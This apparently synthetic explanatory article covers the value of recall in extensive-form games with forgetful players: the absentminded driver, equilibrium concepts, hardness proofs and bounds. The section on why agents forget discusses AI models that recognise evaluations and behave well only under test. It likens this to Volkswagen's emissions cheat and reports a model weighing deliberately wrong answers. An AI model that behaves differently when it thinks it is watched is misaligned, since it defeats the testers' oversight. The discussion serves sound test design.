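# The value of recall: what a player gains or loses by remembering in extensive-form games

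## Games with forgetful players, and why an AI agent might be one

The value of recall measures how much a player gains or loses by remembering. It is what the player earns in a game when it remembers everything it has seen and done there, divided by what it earns in the same game when it forgets some of it. Berker, Tewolde and colleagues introduced this ratio in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024). Game theorists usually assume that players never forget, so they rarely ask what memory is worth. Berker and colleagues ask largely because of AI agents, whose builders can decide what the agents remember.

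### Trees, information sets and memory

An extensive-form game has the shape of a tree. Play starts at the root and moves down one branch at a time. Each branching point, or node, belongs either to a player, who picks an action, or to chance, in which case fixed probabilities determine the branch, as in a die roll. Play stops at an end point, where each player receives a payoff. Many of the examples in this subject have only one player.

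Players often have to move without knowing exactly where in the tree they are. An information set is a group of nodes that a player cannot tell apart when it has to act. All the nodes in a set must offer the same actions, or the player could use the available actions to tell them apart. A strategy fixes an action, or a probability for each action, at every information set, so it must use the same action or probabilities at every node in the set. Most of what is odd about forgetful players comes from this restriction. The player does know the whole tree, including which nodes it will be unable to tell apart.

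A player has perfect recall if its own history is the same at any two nodes in the same information set, meaning that it passed through the same information sets in the same order and took the same action at each. Otherwise it has imperfect recall. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) uses an older result by Ritzberger to split perfect recall into three independent requirements. The player never forgets what it did, never forgets what it knew, and can always tell its past from its future. A player that fails the last requirement can be absentminded, which means that a single play of the game can pass through the same information set more than once. When an absentminded player faces a choice, it does not know whether it has already made that choice.

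A player with imperfect recall forgets something she knew, while a player with imperfect information, the more familiar handicap, never knew it. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with both. A footballer taking a penalty picks a side before the whistle and again just before she kicks, by which time she has forgotten her first choice. The shot can succeed only if the two choices match. The shooter has imperfect recall. The goalkeeper, who has to dive without having seen either choice, has imperfect information but may have a perfect memory.

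The distinction between imperfect information and imperfect recall is not sharp. Berker and colleagues point out that adding dummy nodes can turn any game of imperfect information into one whose only imperfection is imperfect recall. Roughly, the player sees the hidden fact at a point where it can't act on that fact, then forgets it. The value of memory in a situation therefore depends partly on how the modeller draws the game tree.

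### The absentminded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) gives the standard example. A man in a bar is planning his drive home along a highway with two exits. The first exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), the second leads home (payoff 4), and if he passes both he ends up at a motel (payoff 1). He knows that the exits look the same and that when he reaches one, he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

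Both intersections lie in one information set, so a plan without chance in it can only be "always exit", which pays 0, or "always continue", which pays 1. Getting home would take different actions at two places he cannot distinguish. But suppose he continues with probability p at each intersection, drawing afresh each time. He exits at the first with probability 1 − p and gets nothing. He reaches home with probability p(1 − p), and the motel with probability p². His expected payoff is

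4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²,

which is largest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Even a fair coin gets him 1.25. A driver who remembers continues once, exits once and collects 4, so for this driver memory triples the payoff.

A single player with perfect recall never needs to randomise, but the absentminded driver does. If no play of the game visits an information set twice, the expected payoff is linear in the probability of each action there. A linear function is highest at an end of its range, so some action is best or tied for best, and the player loses nothing by always taking it. Repeating the argument for each information set gives a plan with no randomness that does at least as well. The argument fails for the driver because he can reach the same information set twice, which makes his payoff quadratic in p, and a quadratic can be highest at a p between 0 and 1. Piccione and Rubinstein,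 who credit the result to Isbell (1957), prove that absentmindedness is the only kind of forgetting that can make randomising strictly better for a lone player. The driver also has to randomise on the road, because tossing a coin in the bar and sticking to the result only averages the payoffs of 0 and 1 from his two plans without randomness.

The example is famous for a puzzle about what the driver should think once he is on the highway. Suppose he cannot randomise and has settled on "always continue". When he reaches an intersection, he gives even odds to each, because his plan takes him through both, so leaving now would pay 2 on average. He therefore wants to drop a plan that was optimal when he made it, though nothing unexpected has happened. The problem remains if he can randomise. Under the plan p = 2/3, he should believe he is at the first intersection with probability 3/5, and if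 he then chooses a new p for the rest of the journey, he picks 1/3. The only plan he would not want to change in this way is to exit with probability 5/9, which pays about 1.19, less than the 4/3 he gets from p = 2/3.

The calculation is flawed, or at least asymmetric, because the driver applies his change of mind to any intersection ahead of him but not to the one behind him. Suppose instead that he treats the present choice as a single act and expects to continue with probability 2/3 if he ever has to choose again. Then exiting now and continuing both have an expected payoff of 8/5, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein offered this as one possible resolution but declined to endorse it as the right one. Aumann, Hart and Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the considerations at the planning stage and on the road do differ, but that there is no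 paradox or inconsistency.

### Three kinds of equilibrium

The value of recall compares payoffs, so defining it requires specifying how the players behave in each version of the game. Berker and colleagues mainly use three assumptions about this behavior.

- In a Nash equilibrium, no player can raise its expected payoff by switching to any other strategy while the other players keep theirs. With one player, this is simply an optimal strategy.
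- In an EDT equilibrium, no player gains by changing its randomised action at a single information set, where the change applies at every visit to that set.
- In a CDT equilibrium, no player expects to gain by deviating on one visit to an information set, while it follows its strategy at every other visit. Mathematically, each player's strategy is a first-order point of its payoff (a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker or KKT point), meaning that no small shift of probability between actions raises the payoff to first order.

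The abbreviations stand for evidential and causal decision theory. On the evidential view, an absentminded player's choice to exit is evidence that it exits every time it faces the same situation, so the player should evaluate the choice as a policy for all visits. On the causal view, the choice causes only the current action.

Both EDT and CDT equilibrium treat a forgetful player as a team of separate selves with the same payoff, an approach that goes back to Kuhn (1953). The idea is that a player at one information set cannot control what it does at the others. It cannot leave itself a note, so it has to take its own actions elsewhere as given, just as it does other people's. Under perfect recall, if no single self can improve the payoff, the whole strategy is optimal, provided the selves hold sensible beliefs and also act sensibly at points that play never reaches. Under imperfect recall,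 the strategy can be suboptimal even when all these conditions hold.

*Imperfect-Recall Games* gives a small example. A player chooses left or right twice and has forgotten the first choice by the time of the second. The payoff is 2 for choosing right twice, 1 for choosing left twice, and 0 for a mismatch. Choosing left twice is an EDT equilibrium because changing only one of the choices would reduce the payoff to 0. It is not optimal, and it remains an equilibrium however much the payoff for choosing right twice is raised.

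CDT equilibrium is an even weaker condition. In the same paper's three-exit version of the driver's highway, the driver gets 6 for leaving at the third exit and 0 otherwise. "Always exit" earns 0 but is a CDT equilibrium, because a driver who deviates once passes the first exit and then, following his strategy, leaves at the second, where the payoff is also 0. It is not an EDT equilibrium, because switching to a coin toss at every exit would earn him 0.75 on average.

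Every Nash equilibrium is an EDT equilibrium, and every EDT equilibrium is a CDT equilibrium, but the converses are false. EDT and CDT equilibria coincide when there is no absentmindedness, and Nash and EDT equilibria coincide when each player has only one information set. In the original driver problem, all three concepts give p = 2/3.

The weaker concepts matter more because a finite game with forgetful players may have no Nash equilibrium, whereas every finite game with perfect recall has one. Wichardt (2008), in *Existence of Nash equilibria in finite extensive form games with imperfect recall*, gave an example of a game without one, and the penalty shoot-out is a variation on it. If either side favoured one direction, the other could exploit it, so in equilibrium both would have to play fifty-fifty. But if the shooter picks at random each time, her two choices conflict half the time,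 so she would do better to choose left both times. The goalkeeper would then dive left, and the shooter would do better to switch to right, so there is no equilibrium. There would be one if the shooter could toss a coin beforehand and follow it at both choices, but she would have to remember the toss.

EDT equilibria can also fail to exist in games with several players. CDT equilibria always exist in finite games, which follows from results in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018). In single-player games, all three kinds of equilibrium exist, because an optimal strategy always exists and satisfies all three definitions.

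### Why anyone would want an agent that forgets

For a long time, the theory of imperfect recall had no clear use. Piccione and Rubinstein wrote that only a model that clearly explained some economic phenomenon would prove its relevance to economics, and they did not supply one. People forget, but nobody can predict what a given person will forget or when, so it is hard to draw the information sets. Berker and colleagues argue that AI reverses the situation. A designer can specify exactly which information an agent gives up, and this defines the agent's information sets.

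Computers have plenty of reliable memory, but that does not settle whether perfect recall fits AI agents better than it fits people, because forgetting is not always a defect. In at least four settings, designers either want an agent to forget or the structure of the problem causes it to.

The first is compression. Poker is too large to solve directly, so researchers solve a smaller version and apply its solution to the full game. One way to shrink the game is to let the modelled player forget unimportant details of earlier rounds, which leaves room to describe the current round in more detail. Abstractions of this kind were a key component of the first AIs to play no-limit Texas hold'em at a superhuman level. The forgetting is a computational convenience, since the real game still has perfect recall, and researchers choose forms of forgetting that keep the smaller game easy to solve.

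One can model a team as a single forgetful player, although none of its members forgets anything. Two bridge partners, for example, share a goal but hold different cards and may not tell each other what they hold. In the model, the pair becomes one player who sees the first partner's hand when acting for that partner and has forgotten it when acting for the second. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats team games and imperfect-recall games as two descriptions of the same thing. The paper mostly lets partners coordinate their randomness before play, whereas in the equilibria above each self randomises independently, so results do not always transfer directly.

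A program running on many machines at once can be modelled in the same way. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) describes a content recommender that runs on many phones and has no contact with its developer for a day. If every copy follows the same deterministic rule, every user sees the same content and the developer learns very little, so the copies should randomise.

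Privacy is one reason to make an agent actually forget. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical medical AI that looks for suitable blood donors. Candidates will hesitate to reveal their HIV status or medical history unless the system deletes what it learns about those it turns down. In the formal model, the agent remembers the suitable candidates it has found but forgets having selected the others. It can therefore waste a later turn on someone it has already ruled out, like a Battleship player who cannot recall which shots missed.

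Deleting information helps only if people believe it has been deleted. Schlegel and Sun observe that humans cannot selectively forget, while an instance of a language model can examine a secret and then lose it. Without some constraint, however, an agent could keep a hidden copy. To make the promise to delete credible, Schlegel and Sun propose secure hardware that lets outsiders verify which code is running. They acknowledge that such hardware has known weaknesses.

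The last use is testing. Suppose a company tests whether a coding assistant would plant security holes on purpose, and will release it only if it finds none. An assistant that can recognise a test could behave well there and differently afterwards, as Volkswagen's diesel software did with emissions tests. If it cannot recognise a test, then test and real use lie in the same information set, and it has to act the same way in both. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, identify two benefits for the tester. Making tests indistinguishable from real use can expose a misaligned system during testing, and it can discipline the system's behaviour in real use, since any task might be a test. Berker and colleagues use the same pattern in their main example of harmful memory, in which an investment bot cannot tell a free trial from real use.

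All of this depends on the agent being unable to tell a test from the real task, and a designer can't simply stipulate that. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) cites cases in which production language models correctly recognised an evaluation. In one, Claude 3.7 considered giving wrong answers on purpose, concluded that it was probably facing a test of its ethics, and submitted the correct ones. If a model can reliably recognise tests, the test and the real task are no longer in the same information set.

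## How the value of recall is defined and how hard it is to compute

Measuring the value of recall requires comparing a game in which a player forgets with a version in which the player remembers. Many such versions exist, and Berker and colleagues use the one that restores what the player once knew and adds no other information.

### Splitting the information sets

The perfect recall refinement of a game keeps the tree, the chance probabilities and the payoffs, and changes only one player's information sets. It splits each set according to the player's record at each node, meaning the player's past information sets and actions in order. Nodes in a set stay together only if they have the same record. The absentminded driver's record is empty at the first exit and has one entry at the second ("reached an exit, continued"), so the refinement puts the two exits in different sets and he can tell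 them apart.

Berker and colleagues prove that one round of splitting is enough. This needs proof because the records refer to information sets, which the procedure changes, so two nodes with equal records before the split might have unequal ones after it and need splitting again. If two nodes have the same record, the player's earlier moves on the two paths pair off, with each pair in the same information set. The records at each pair also agree, because they are the opening parts of two identical lists. The procedure therefore keeps every pair together, and the two nodes still have the same record afterwards.

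Other ways of splitting the sets also produce perfect recall. The most extreme puts every node in its own set, which gives the player perfect information. But any split that produces perfect recall must separate all the nodes that the refinement separates. The refinement is therefore the coarsest such split, and any finer one gives the player information it never had.

### The ratio

Write Γ for the original game, R₁(Γ) for its perfect recall refinement with respect to player 1, and u₁ for player 1's payoff. The value of recall is

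VoR(Γ) = u₁(R₁(Γ)) / u₁(Γ),

with both payoffs taken under the same solution concept. Only player 1 gets its memory back, and only its payoff counts. For a whole class of games, the value of recall is the supremum of this ratio over the class.

A small game from the paper shows why the choice of refinement matters. Chance picks branch A or branch B with probability 1/2 each. In A, R ends the game with a payoff of 0, while L leads to a second choice, where L pays 0 and R pays 3. In B there is only one choice, and L pays 0 and R pays 1. All three decision points lie in one information set, so the player knows neither which branch it is in nor whether it has already moved. If it plays L with probability x, its expected payoff is

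½[3x(1 − x) + (1 − x)] = ½(1 + 2x − 3x²),

which is largest at x = 1/3, where it equals 2/3.

When the player's memory is restored, the opening decision in A and the decision in B stay in the same information set because both have empty records. The second decision in A has a record with one entry, so it gets its own set. The player can now choose L first and R if there is a second choice, which earns 3 in A and 0 in B, or 3/2 on average. The player still can't see which branch chance picked, so it can't also collect the 1 in B. With perfect information it could, earning 2 on average.

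The value of recall is therefore (3/2)/(2/3) = 9/4. Using perfect information instead would give a ratio of 3, but part of that gain comes from seeing chance's move, which the player never saw in the original game.

These are optimal payoffs, and a lone player has only one optimal payoff. But a game can have several equilibria with different payoffs, so in general the ratio must be defined for a particular solution concept and for either the best or the worst outcome for player 1. The choice can matter even in a tiny game, such as the earlier one in which a forgetful player chooses left or right twice, for a payoff of 2 (both right), 1 (both left) or 0 (a mismatch). Under optimal play the value of recall is 1, because the player can settle on right in advance and doesn't need to remember anything. If the player instead chooses right with probability 1/3 each time, both actions have an expected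 payoff of 2/3 at either choice, so no change at a single information set helps. This is the worst EDT equilibrium. With recall, the worst EDT equilibrium is to choose left twice, for a payoff of 1. The value of recall is therefore 3/2 under the worst EDT equilibrium and 1 under the best.

The ratio is undefined if the equilibrium in question doesn't exist, as with Nash equilibrium in the penalty shoot-out, or if the forgetful player's payoff is 0.

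The name "value of recall" has a precedent in *The strategic value of recall* (Peretz, 2012), which studies two-player zero-sum games repeated over many periods, where at least one player can base its actions only on the last k periods. There, "value" means the payoff of the repeated game under best play, not a ratio of payoffs with and without memory. The paper gives a formula for this value in terms of the one-period game, the number of periods and the players' recall.

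### Changing the number without changing the play

Two changes to a game leave everyone's behaviour as it was but alter the value of recall.

One is to add dummy nodes, which turn imperfect information into imperfect recall. Suppose we insert a node with a single action, in its own information set, before each of the player's decisions in the two-branch game. The player knows exactly where it is at the dummy node, but forgets this by the real decision that follows, where its information set is the same as before. The best payoff is still 2/3. However, every real decision now has a different record, so the perfect recall refinement gives the player perfect information and a payoff of 2. The value of recall therefore rises from 9/4 to 3, which using the coarsest refinement was supposed to prevent.

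This is less of a problem for AI agents than for people. An extensive-form game records what a player knows only at the points where the player moves, so a dummy node is the natural way to represent an agent that received a fact between decisions and then lost it. The trees with and without dummy nodes describe agents with different inputs. The agent behaves the same way in both, so an outsider who sees only its behaviour can't tell which tree is right, but a designer who knows what the agent received and what the system deleted can.

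The other change is to add a constant to every payoff. Berker and colleagues assume non-negative payoffs "without loss of generality", which is harmless for finding equilibria but not for the ratio. The following calculation is not in their paper, but it uses only the numbers above. Adding 1 to every payoff in the two-branch game gives the forgetful player 5/3 and the remembering player 5/2, so the value of recall drops from 9/4 to 3/2. Adding 100 instead lowers it to about 1.008, although the player gains 5/6 from remembering in every case.

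A single value of recall therefore means little unless the payoffs have a natural zero, as they do when they count the suitable donors an agent has found. Upper bounds on the ratio are safer, provided they hold for every choice of non-negative payoffs on a given tree, because they then also cover the shifted game.

### Why the ratio is hard to compute

Berker and colleagues prove that computing the value of recall is NP-hard under Nash, EDT and CDT equilibrium, in the best and the worst case, even with a single player. This means that a fast algorithm for it, one whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the input, would yield fast algorithms for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists think no such algorithm exists (P ≠ NP).

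Under optimal play, the value of recall is hard to compute because its denominator, the forgetful player's best payoff, is NP-hard to find. The numerator is easier, since the perfect-recall refinement is easy to build and a polynomial-time algorithm can find a lone player's optimal strategy in it. A fast method for computing the ratio would therefore also give the denominator, by dividing the numerator by the ratio. As Tewolde and colleagues explained in 2023, the forgetful player's payoff is a polynomial in its action probabilities, like the driver's 4p − 3p². Conversely, any such polynomial is the payoff of some game in which chance picks one of the terms and the player makes one decision for each variable in it. Maximising polynomials over probabilities is known to be hard. Finding the forgetful player's best payoff remains NP-hard in trees of depth 3 with only one information set, and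 it is also NP-hard without absentmindedness, in trees of depth 4 with two actions per information set.

Approximation is also hard. Under any of these solution concepts, no algorithm can get within an arbitrary error margin ε in time polynomial in both the size of the game and 1/ε, unless NP = ZPP. (ZPP is the class of problems that a randomised algorithm can solve without error in polynomial time on average, and few expect it to equal NP.) For the worst EDT and CDT equilibria, Berker and colleagues prove the stronger result that no polynomial-time algorithm can get within any fixed factor of the answer, however large, unless P = NP.

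The proof of the stronger result starts from 3SAT, a standard hard problem. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which involves three true-or-false variables and rules out one combination of their values. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of values satisfies every clause.

Berker and colleagues turn the formula into a game for one player. The player first chooses whether to stop, for a small payoff η, or to continue. If the player continues, chance picks one of the n clauses at random, and the player learns which one at a dummy node. The player then forgets the clause and sets its three variables one by one. Each variable has a single information set across all the clauses, so the player must treat it the same way wherever it appears. The payoff is η if the clause is satisfied and η + 8Mηn if it is violated, where M can be arbitrarily large.

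Suppose a satisfying assignment exists. The player can plan to stop at once, and to follow that assignment if it did continue. Continuing would also yield η, and changing a variable's value makes no difference because play never reaches that decision. This plan is therefore an EDT equilibrium with the lowest payoff in the game.

Suppose instead that no satisfying assignment exists. Then, whatever probabilities the player uses, the assignment that gives each variable its more likely value violates some clause. Chance picks that clause with probability 1/n, and the player then sets all three of its variables to the violating values with probability at least 1/8. Continuing therefore yields a payoff of at least (1 + M)η, so the player continues in every EDT equilibrium, and the worst equilibrium yields at least this much.

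With recall, the worst equilibrium gives the player η whether or not the formula has a solution. The player remembers the clause, so it can plan to satisfy that clause alone and stop at once. The value of recall is thus 1 if the formula has a solution and at most 1/(1 + M) if it has none. Even a very rough estimate would distinguish the two cases and so solve 3SAT. The game has no absentmindedness, so the same argument applies to CDT equilibria.

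These results concern the hardest games, but some kinds of forgetting are much easier to handle. One is A-loss recall, in which the player may forget its own earlier actions but nothing else. Single-player games of this kind can be solved in polynomial time. *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan, 2025) extends this easy class by reordering moves. In one example, Alice gets partial information about a die roll and picks a side of a coin, and then Bob picks a side of his own coin without seeing anything. Treated as a single player, the pair has forgotten Alice's information by the time Bob moves. If Bob moves first, the payoffs are the same, but the pair forgets only Bob's action, so the game has A-loss recall. Any game without absentmindedness can be converted into an A-loss game, but the new game may be exponentially larger.

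Carminati and colleagues measure the difficulty more precisely for games in which players always know how many moves have been made. Their representation of a game grows exponentially only with a measure of how much information a player can forget. They show that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, this is close to the best possible size, even with one player. In their experiments, the method was much faster than earlier ones when players could forget little information.

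### Choosing what to remember

A designer may be able to give a player some extra memory but not perfect recall. Berker and colleagues model this by allowing k splits, each of which divides one information set in two without going beyond the perfect recall refinement. They limit the number of splits because many algorithms need more computation as the number of information sets grows. The problem is to find the k splits that raise the player's optimal payoff the most.

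This is NP-hard even with an oracle that instantly gives the optimal payoff of any single-player game, so the difficulty doesn't come from solving the games. The proof uses a problem called exact cover by 3-sets: given n items and a list of triples of items, decide whether some of the triples together contain every item exactly once. In the corresponding game, chance draws an item, and the player sees it, forgets it and names a triple from the list. The player earns 1 if the triple contains the item and 0 otherwise.

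With six items and the triples {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} and {2,3,4}, a player with no memory earns 1/2. One split lets the player remember which of two groups the item belonged to. The player then always wins if the groups are {1,2,3} and {4,5,6}, but earns at most 2/3 if they are {1,2,4} and {3,5,6}.

In general, n/3 − 1 splits create n/3 groups. To win every time, the player needs each group to be covered by a single triple. No triple covers more than three items, so every group must have exactly three items and be a triple on the list. The groups then form an exact cover, so finding the best use of a limited memory would solve the puzzle. An oracle can score any proposed set of splits, but there may be far too many sets to try.

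### What solvers can do in practice

In their 2026 benchmark paper, Tewolde and colleagues tested current methods on 61 single-player problems they generated in three families: agents that face tests before deployment, searches under privacy constraints like the blood donor example, and random trees. Gurobi, a commercial solver that guarantees an optimal solution if it finishes, did not finish within the four-hour limit on the agent-testing problems with more than about 100,000 nodes or on the others with more than about 20,000.

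Methods that look only for first-order solutions, which are CDT equilibria, handled trees with millions of nodes. The best method overall belonged to the regret matching family, which researchers had used mainly for two-player zero-sum games such as poker. At each information set, the algorithm estimates how much the player would gain by switching to each action on one visit, and adds it to a running total for that action. It then plays the actions with positive totals in proportion to those totals, and repeats. A variant called RM+ also resets negative totals to zero. On a testing problem with 66,000 nodes, RM+ found the same payoff as Gurobi in about four seconds, while Gurobi took an hour and a half. With four million nodes, RM+ took seven minutes and ordinary gradient descent took 45 minutes.

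RM+ converged on 90 percent of the problems and gradient descent on 72 percent. AMSGrad, a more elaborate gradient method, converged on 98 percent, but with the best of 27 settings chosen for each problem, whereas regret matching has no settings to tune. *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (2025) proves that RM+ converges on problems of this kind.

The guarantee covers only convergence to a CDT equilibrium, which need not be optimal. On the testing and privacy problems that Gurobi solved, the first-order methods also found the optimal payoff. They did less well on random trees. On one with 42,000 nodes, Gurobi ran out of time with a strategy worth 0.69, while RM+ settled at 0.65 and gradient descent reached 0.55. Tewolde and colleagues also construct problems in which all these methods do arbitrarily badly. In one version, a strategy worth 8.1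 exists, but about 95 percent of starting points lead to a payoff of 0.1.

A first-order solution can understate the forgetful player's best payoff but never overstate it. Dividing the remembering player's payoff by the payoff from that solution therefore gives a value of recall under optimal play that is either correct or too high. In the 42,000-node problem, using the RM+ payoff would inflate this value by at least 6 percent.

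## How much forgetting can cost

The value of recall is hard to compute, but Berker and colleagues show that the shape of the game tree limits how large it can get. Their main bounds are for a single player who acts optimally. Such a player's value of recall is at least 1, because a player who can ignore what they remember is never worse off with more memory.

For a single player acting optimally, the value of recall is exactly 1 if the game has neither absentmindedness nor chance nodes. The player can study the tree beforehand, choose the end point with the highest payoff, and decide which action to take at each information set on the path to it. These instructions never conflict because the path visits no information set twice, and no chance move can take the player off the path. The player therefore gets the highest payoff in the tree without remembering anything that happens during play.

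### Absentmindedness

In one of the paper's examples, a player called Lenny must choose left twice and then right twice. He earns 1 if he succeeds, and his first mistake ends the game with a payoff of 0. His memory resets after every choice, so all four choices lie in one information set, and he has to choose left with the same probability p each time. He succeeds with probability p²(1 − p)², which is largest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1/16. If he could remember his earlier choices, he would earn 1 for certain, so the value of recall is 16. In a version with n choices, the first half left and the second half right, the value of recall is 2ⁿ.

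The same reasoning works for any end point z in a tree without chance nodes. Suppose the path to z passes through an information set I a total of n(I) times and takes action a on n(a) of those visits. A player that wants to reach z should choose a with probability n(a)/n(I), the share of visits on which the path needs it. It then reaches z with probability

α(z) = ∏ (n(a)/n(I))ⁿ⁽ᵃ⁾,

with one factor for each different action on the path. An information set that the path visits only once contributes a factor of 1. Berker and colleagues call α(z) the absentmindedness coefficient of z, and the published version of their paper adds that no strategy reaches z with a higher probability. The reason is familiar from statistics: the coin most likely to produce a given sequence of heads and tails is the one whose bias matches the proportions in the sequence.

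In a game without chance nodes, a player with perfect recall can always reach z*, the end point with the highest payoff. A forgetful player can aim for z* and reach it with probability α(z*). Because payoffs are never negative, the forgetful player's expected payoff is at least α(z*) times that of the player with perfect recall, so the value of recall is at most 1/α(z*).

For the absentminded driver, z* is home. The route there continues once and exits once, so α(z*) = (1/2)² = 1/4 and the bound is 4. The true ratio is only 3, because a driver who misses home may still reach the motel, and the bound leaves out the positive payoff there. If the motel's payoff were zero, the driver could do no better than toss a coin at each exit, for an average payoff of 1, and the ratio would be 4. More generally, in a tree without chance nodes, the largest value of recall that any choice of payoffs can produce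 is exactly the largest 1/α(z). One way to produce it is to put a positive payoff at the end point that is hardest to reach and zero everywhere else.

The loss from forgetting can be huge even in a small game. Lenny's tree with n choices has only n + 1 end points, but his value of recall doubles with every extra choice. With k actions, each visit can multiply 1/α(z) by at most k, so doubling is the most that one visit can contribute when there are two actions.

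### Chance

Chance creates a different problem, because a plan that suits one outcome may fail for another. Suppose chance draws one of n numbers with equal probability and shows it to a player, who must name it twice and earns 1 only if she is right both times. When she gives her second answer, she knows it is the second but has forgotten the number and her first answer. She can get the first answer right, but the second is correct with probability 1/n, so her expected payoff is at most 1/n. With recall she can always earn 1, which is n times as much, so the value of recall is n.

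Berker and colleagues use an averaging argument to bound the loss that chance can cause. The remembering player has an optimal plan that involves no randomising, though chance can still lead this plan to several end points, say ℓ of them. Each end point contributes its payoff times its probability to the expected payoff, so the largest contribution is at least 1/ℓ of the total. A forgetful player without absentmindedness can secure at least that contribution in expectation by fixing the actions on the path to that end point. The value of recall is therefore at most ℓ.

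To bound ℓ from the tree, they define a branching factor β(h) for each chance node h, starting from the bottom. If there are no chance nodes below h, β(h) is the number of branches at h. Otherwise, β(h) is a sum over the branches at h, where a branch with no further chance nodes counts as 1 and any other branch counts as the largest branching factor found in it. For example, if chance either ends the game or lets the player choose between a coin toss and a die roll, the branching factor is 1 + 6 = 7. The coin toss adds nothing because a player with a fixed plan takes only one of the two gambles. The value of recall is at most the largest branching factor in the tree, and Dory's game reaches this bound. Unlike the loss from absentmindedness, the loss from chance cannot exceed the number of end points.

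The bound's weakness is that it ignores the information sets. For example, a player who already has perfect recall gains nothing from the refinement, however large the branching factors are. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) replaces the bound with an exact formula for the worst case over all non-negative payoffs in games without absentmindedness.

The formula depends on which end points a forgetful player can aim for at the same time. For each plan of the remembering player, a conflict graph represents the end points the plan reaches. A line joins two of them if they require different actions at the same information set of the original game, since no single plan of the forgetful player can then reach both. Each end point has a weight equal to its payoff times its chance probability. The remembering player collects the total weight, while a forgetful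 player with a fixed plan can collect only the weight of a set of end points with no lines between them. The worst case for the remembering player's plan is the largest total weight possible when no such conflict-free set weighs more than 1, which is the graph's fractional chromatic number. The worst-case value of recall is the largest such number over all the remembering player's plans.

One of their examples has five equally likely outcomes, arranged in a ring. The player sees the outcome, forgets it, and then makes two binary choices. Each outcome shares one information set with each of its two neighbours, and neighbours need opposite actions there. Suppose the player earns 1 if both choices suit the outcome and 0 otherwise. With recall, the player can always earn 1. Without recall, a fixed plan can't suit two neighbouring outcomes, so it suits at most two of the five and earns at most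 2/5 on average. The value of recall is therefore 5/2. No other payoffs on this tree make it larger, so the branching factor of 5 is twice the true worst case.

The exact formula is hard to use because deciding whether the worst case reaches a given threshold is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy. Computing the branching factor takes only one pass through the tree.

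### Both together

In a game with both absentmindedness and chance, the two bounds multiply. A forgetful player can still aim for one end point, but now has to get past its own absentmindedness as well as chance. It reaches z with probability α(z) times the probability of the chance moves on the path. The averaging argument then shows that the value of recall is at most

max β(h)/α(z),

where the maximum is over all chance nodes h and all end points z.

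The following calculations, which are not in the paper, compare this bound with the actual value of recall in the earlier two-branch game, which is 9/4. Chance has two branches, so β = 2. The end point that pays 3 requires L and then R at the same information set, so α = 1/4. The bound is therefore 2 × 4 = 8. Different payoffs would close only part of the gap. If that end point were the only one that paid anything, the ratio would be 4, the most that any payoffs on this tree can give. The bound is higher than this because it treats both chance outcomes as leading to an end point that is hard to reach, when only one does.

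Other games reach the bound. In one family of them, chance draws one of n outcomes with equal probability. The player sees the outcome, forgets it, and then acts twice at a single information set with 2n actions. Each outcome has its own ordered pair of actions, no two pairs share an action, and the player earns 1 for playing the drawn outcome's pair in order and 0 otherwise. With recall, the player always earns 1. Without recall, its best strategy is to pick one outcome and toss a coin between that outcome's two actions each time. This succeeds with probability 1/4 if the chosen outcome comes up, so the expected payoff is 1/(4n). The value of recall is therefore 4n, which equals β/α. No better general bound is possible in terms of α and β alone, though the bound can be far from the true value for a particular game.

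### When the player does not act optimally

A forgetful player may also settle into an EDT equilibrium that is worse than its optimal strategy. The bounds so far don't cover this loss, which can be arbitrarily large, as in the earlier game of choosing left or right twice.

To limit the loss, Berker and colleagues borrow a condition called smoothness from Tim Roughgarden's work on the price of anarchy, which measures how much a group loses in total when its members each pursue their own interests. They treat the information sets of one player as if they were separate players. Start from any strategy π, switch one information set to the action prescribed by a fixed strategy π\*, and record the payoff. Do this for each information set in turn and take the average. The game is (λ, μ)-smooth if some π\* guarantees that, for every π, this average is at least

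λ × (optimal payoff) − μ × (payoff of π).

In an EDT equilibrium, no change at a single information set raises the payoff, so the equilibrium payoff is at least as large as the average. Rearranging gives

equilibrium payoff ≥ λ/(1 + μ) × optimal payoff.

The paper's example is a game with diminishing returns. At each information set the player picks some items, and the payoff depends on the whole collection. Each item adds no more to a larger collection than to a smaller one. Using a slightly broader definition of smoothness, Berker and colleagues show that the game is smooth with λ = μ = 1, so every EDT equilibrium earns at least half the optimal payoff.

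An equilibrium can earn exactly half the optimal payoff, as in this small search problem, which is not from the paper. A player first searches room A or room B, forgets which, and then searches room A or a closet. Each room holds one item and the closet is empty. The optimal strategy is to search B and then A, which finds both items. Searching A and then the closet finds only one, but it is an EDT equilibrium because switching only the first search to B, or only the second to A, still finds one item.

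Smoothness limits how far an equilibrium can fall below the forgetful player's optimum, and β/α limits how far that optimum can fall below the remembering player's. Multiplying the two gives

value of recall under the worst EDT equilibrium ≤ (1 + μ)/λ × max β(h)/α(z).

Without absentmindedness, the same bound applies to CDT equilibria. The bound is useful only in games that are smooth with reasonable values of λ and μ, which excludes the left-or-right game with a large payoff for choosing right twice.

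### Teams and opponents

Like the bridge partners, any team whose members cannot communicate acts as a single forgetful player. If the members can share everything during play, that player no longer forgets. Berker and colleagues use this to restate two older results about teams as results about the value of recall. Both results involve an opponent, which makes a considerable difference.

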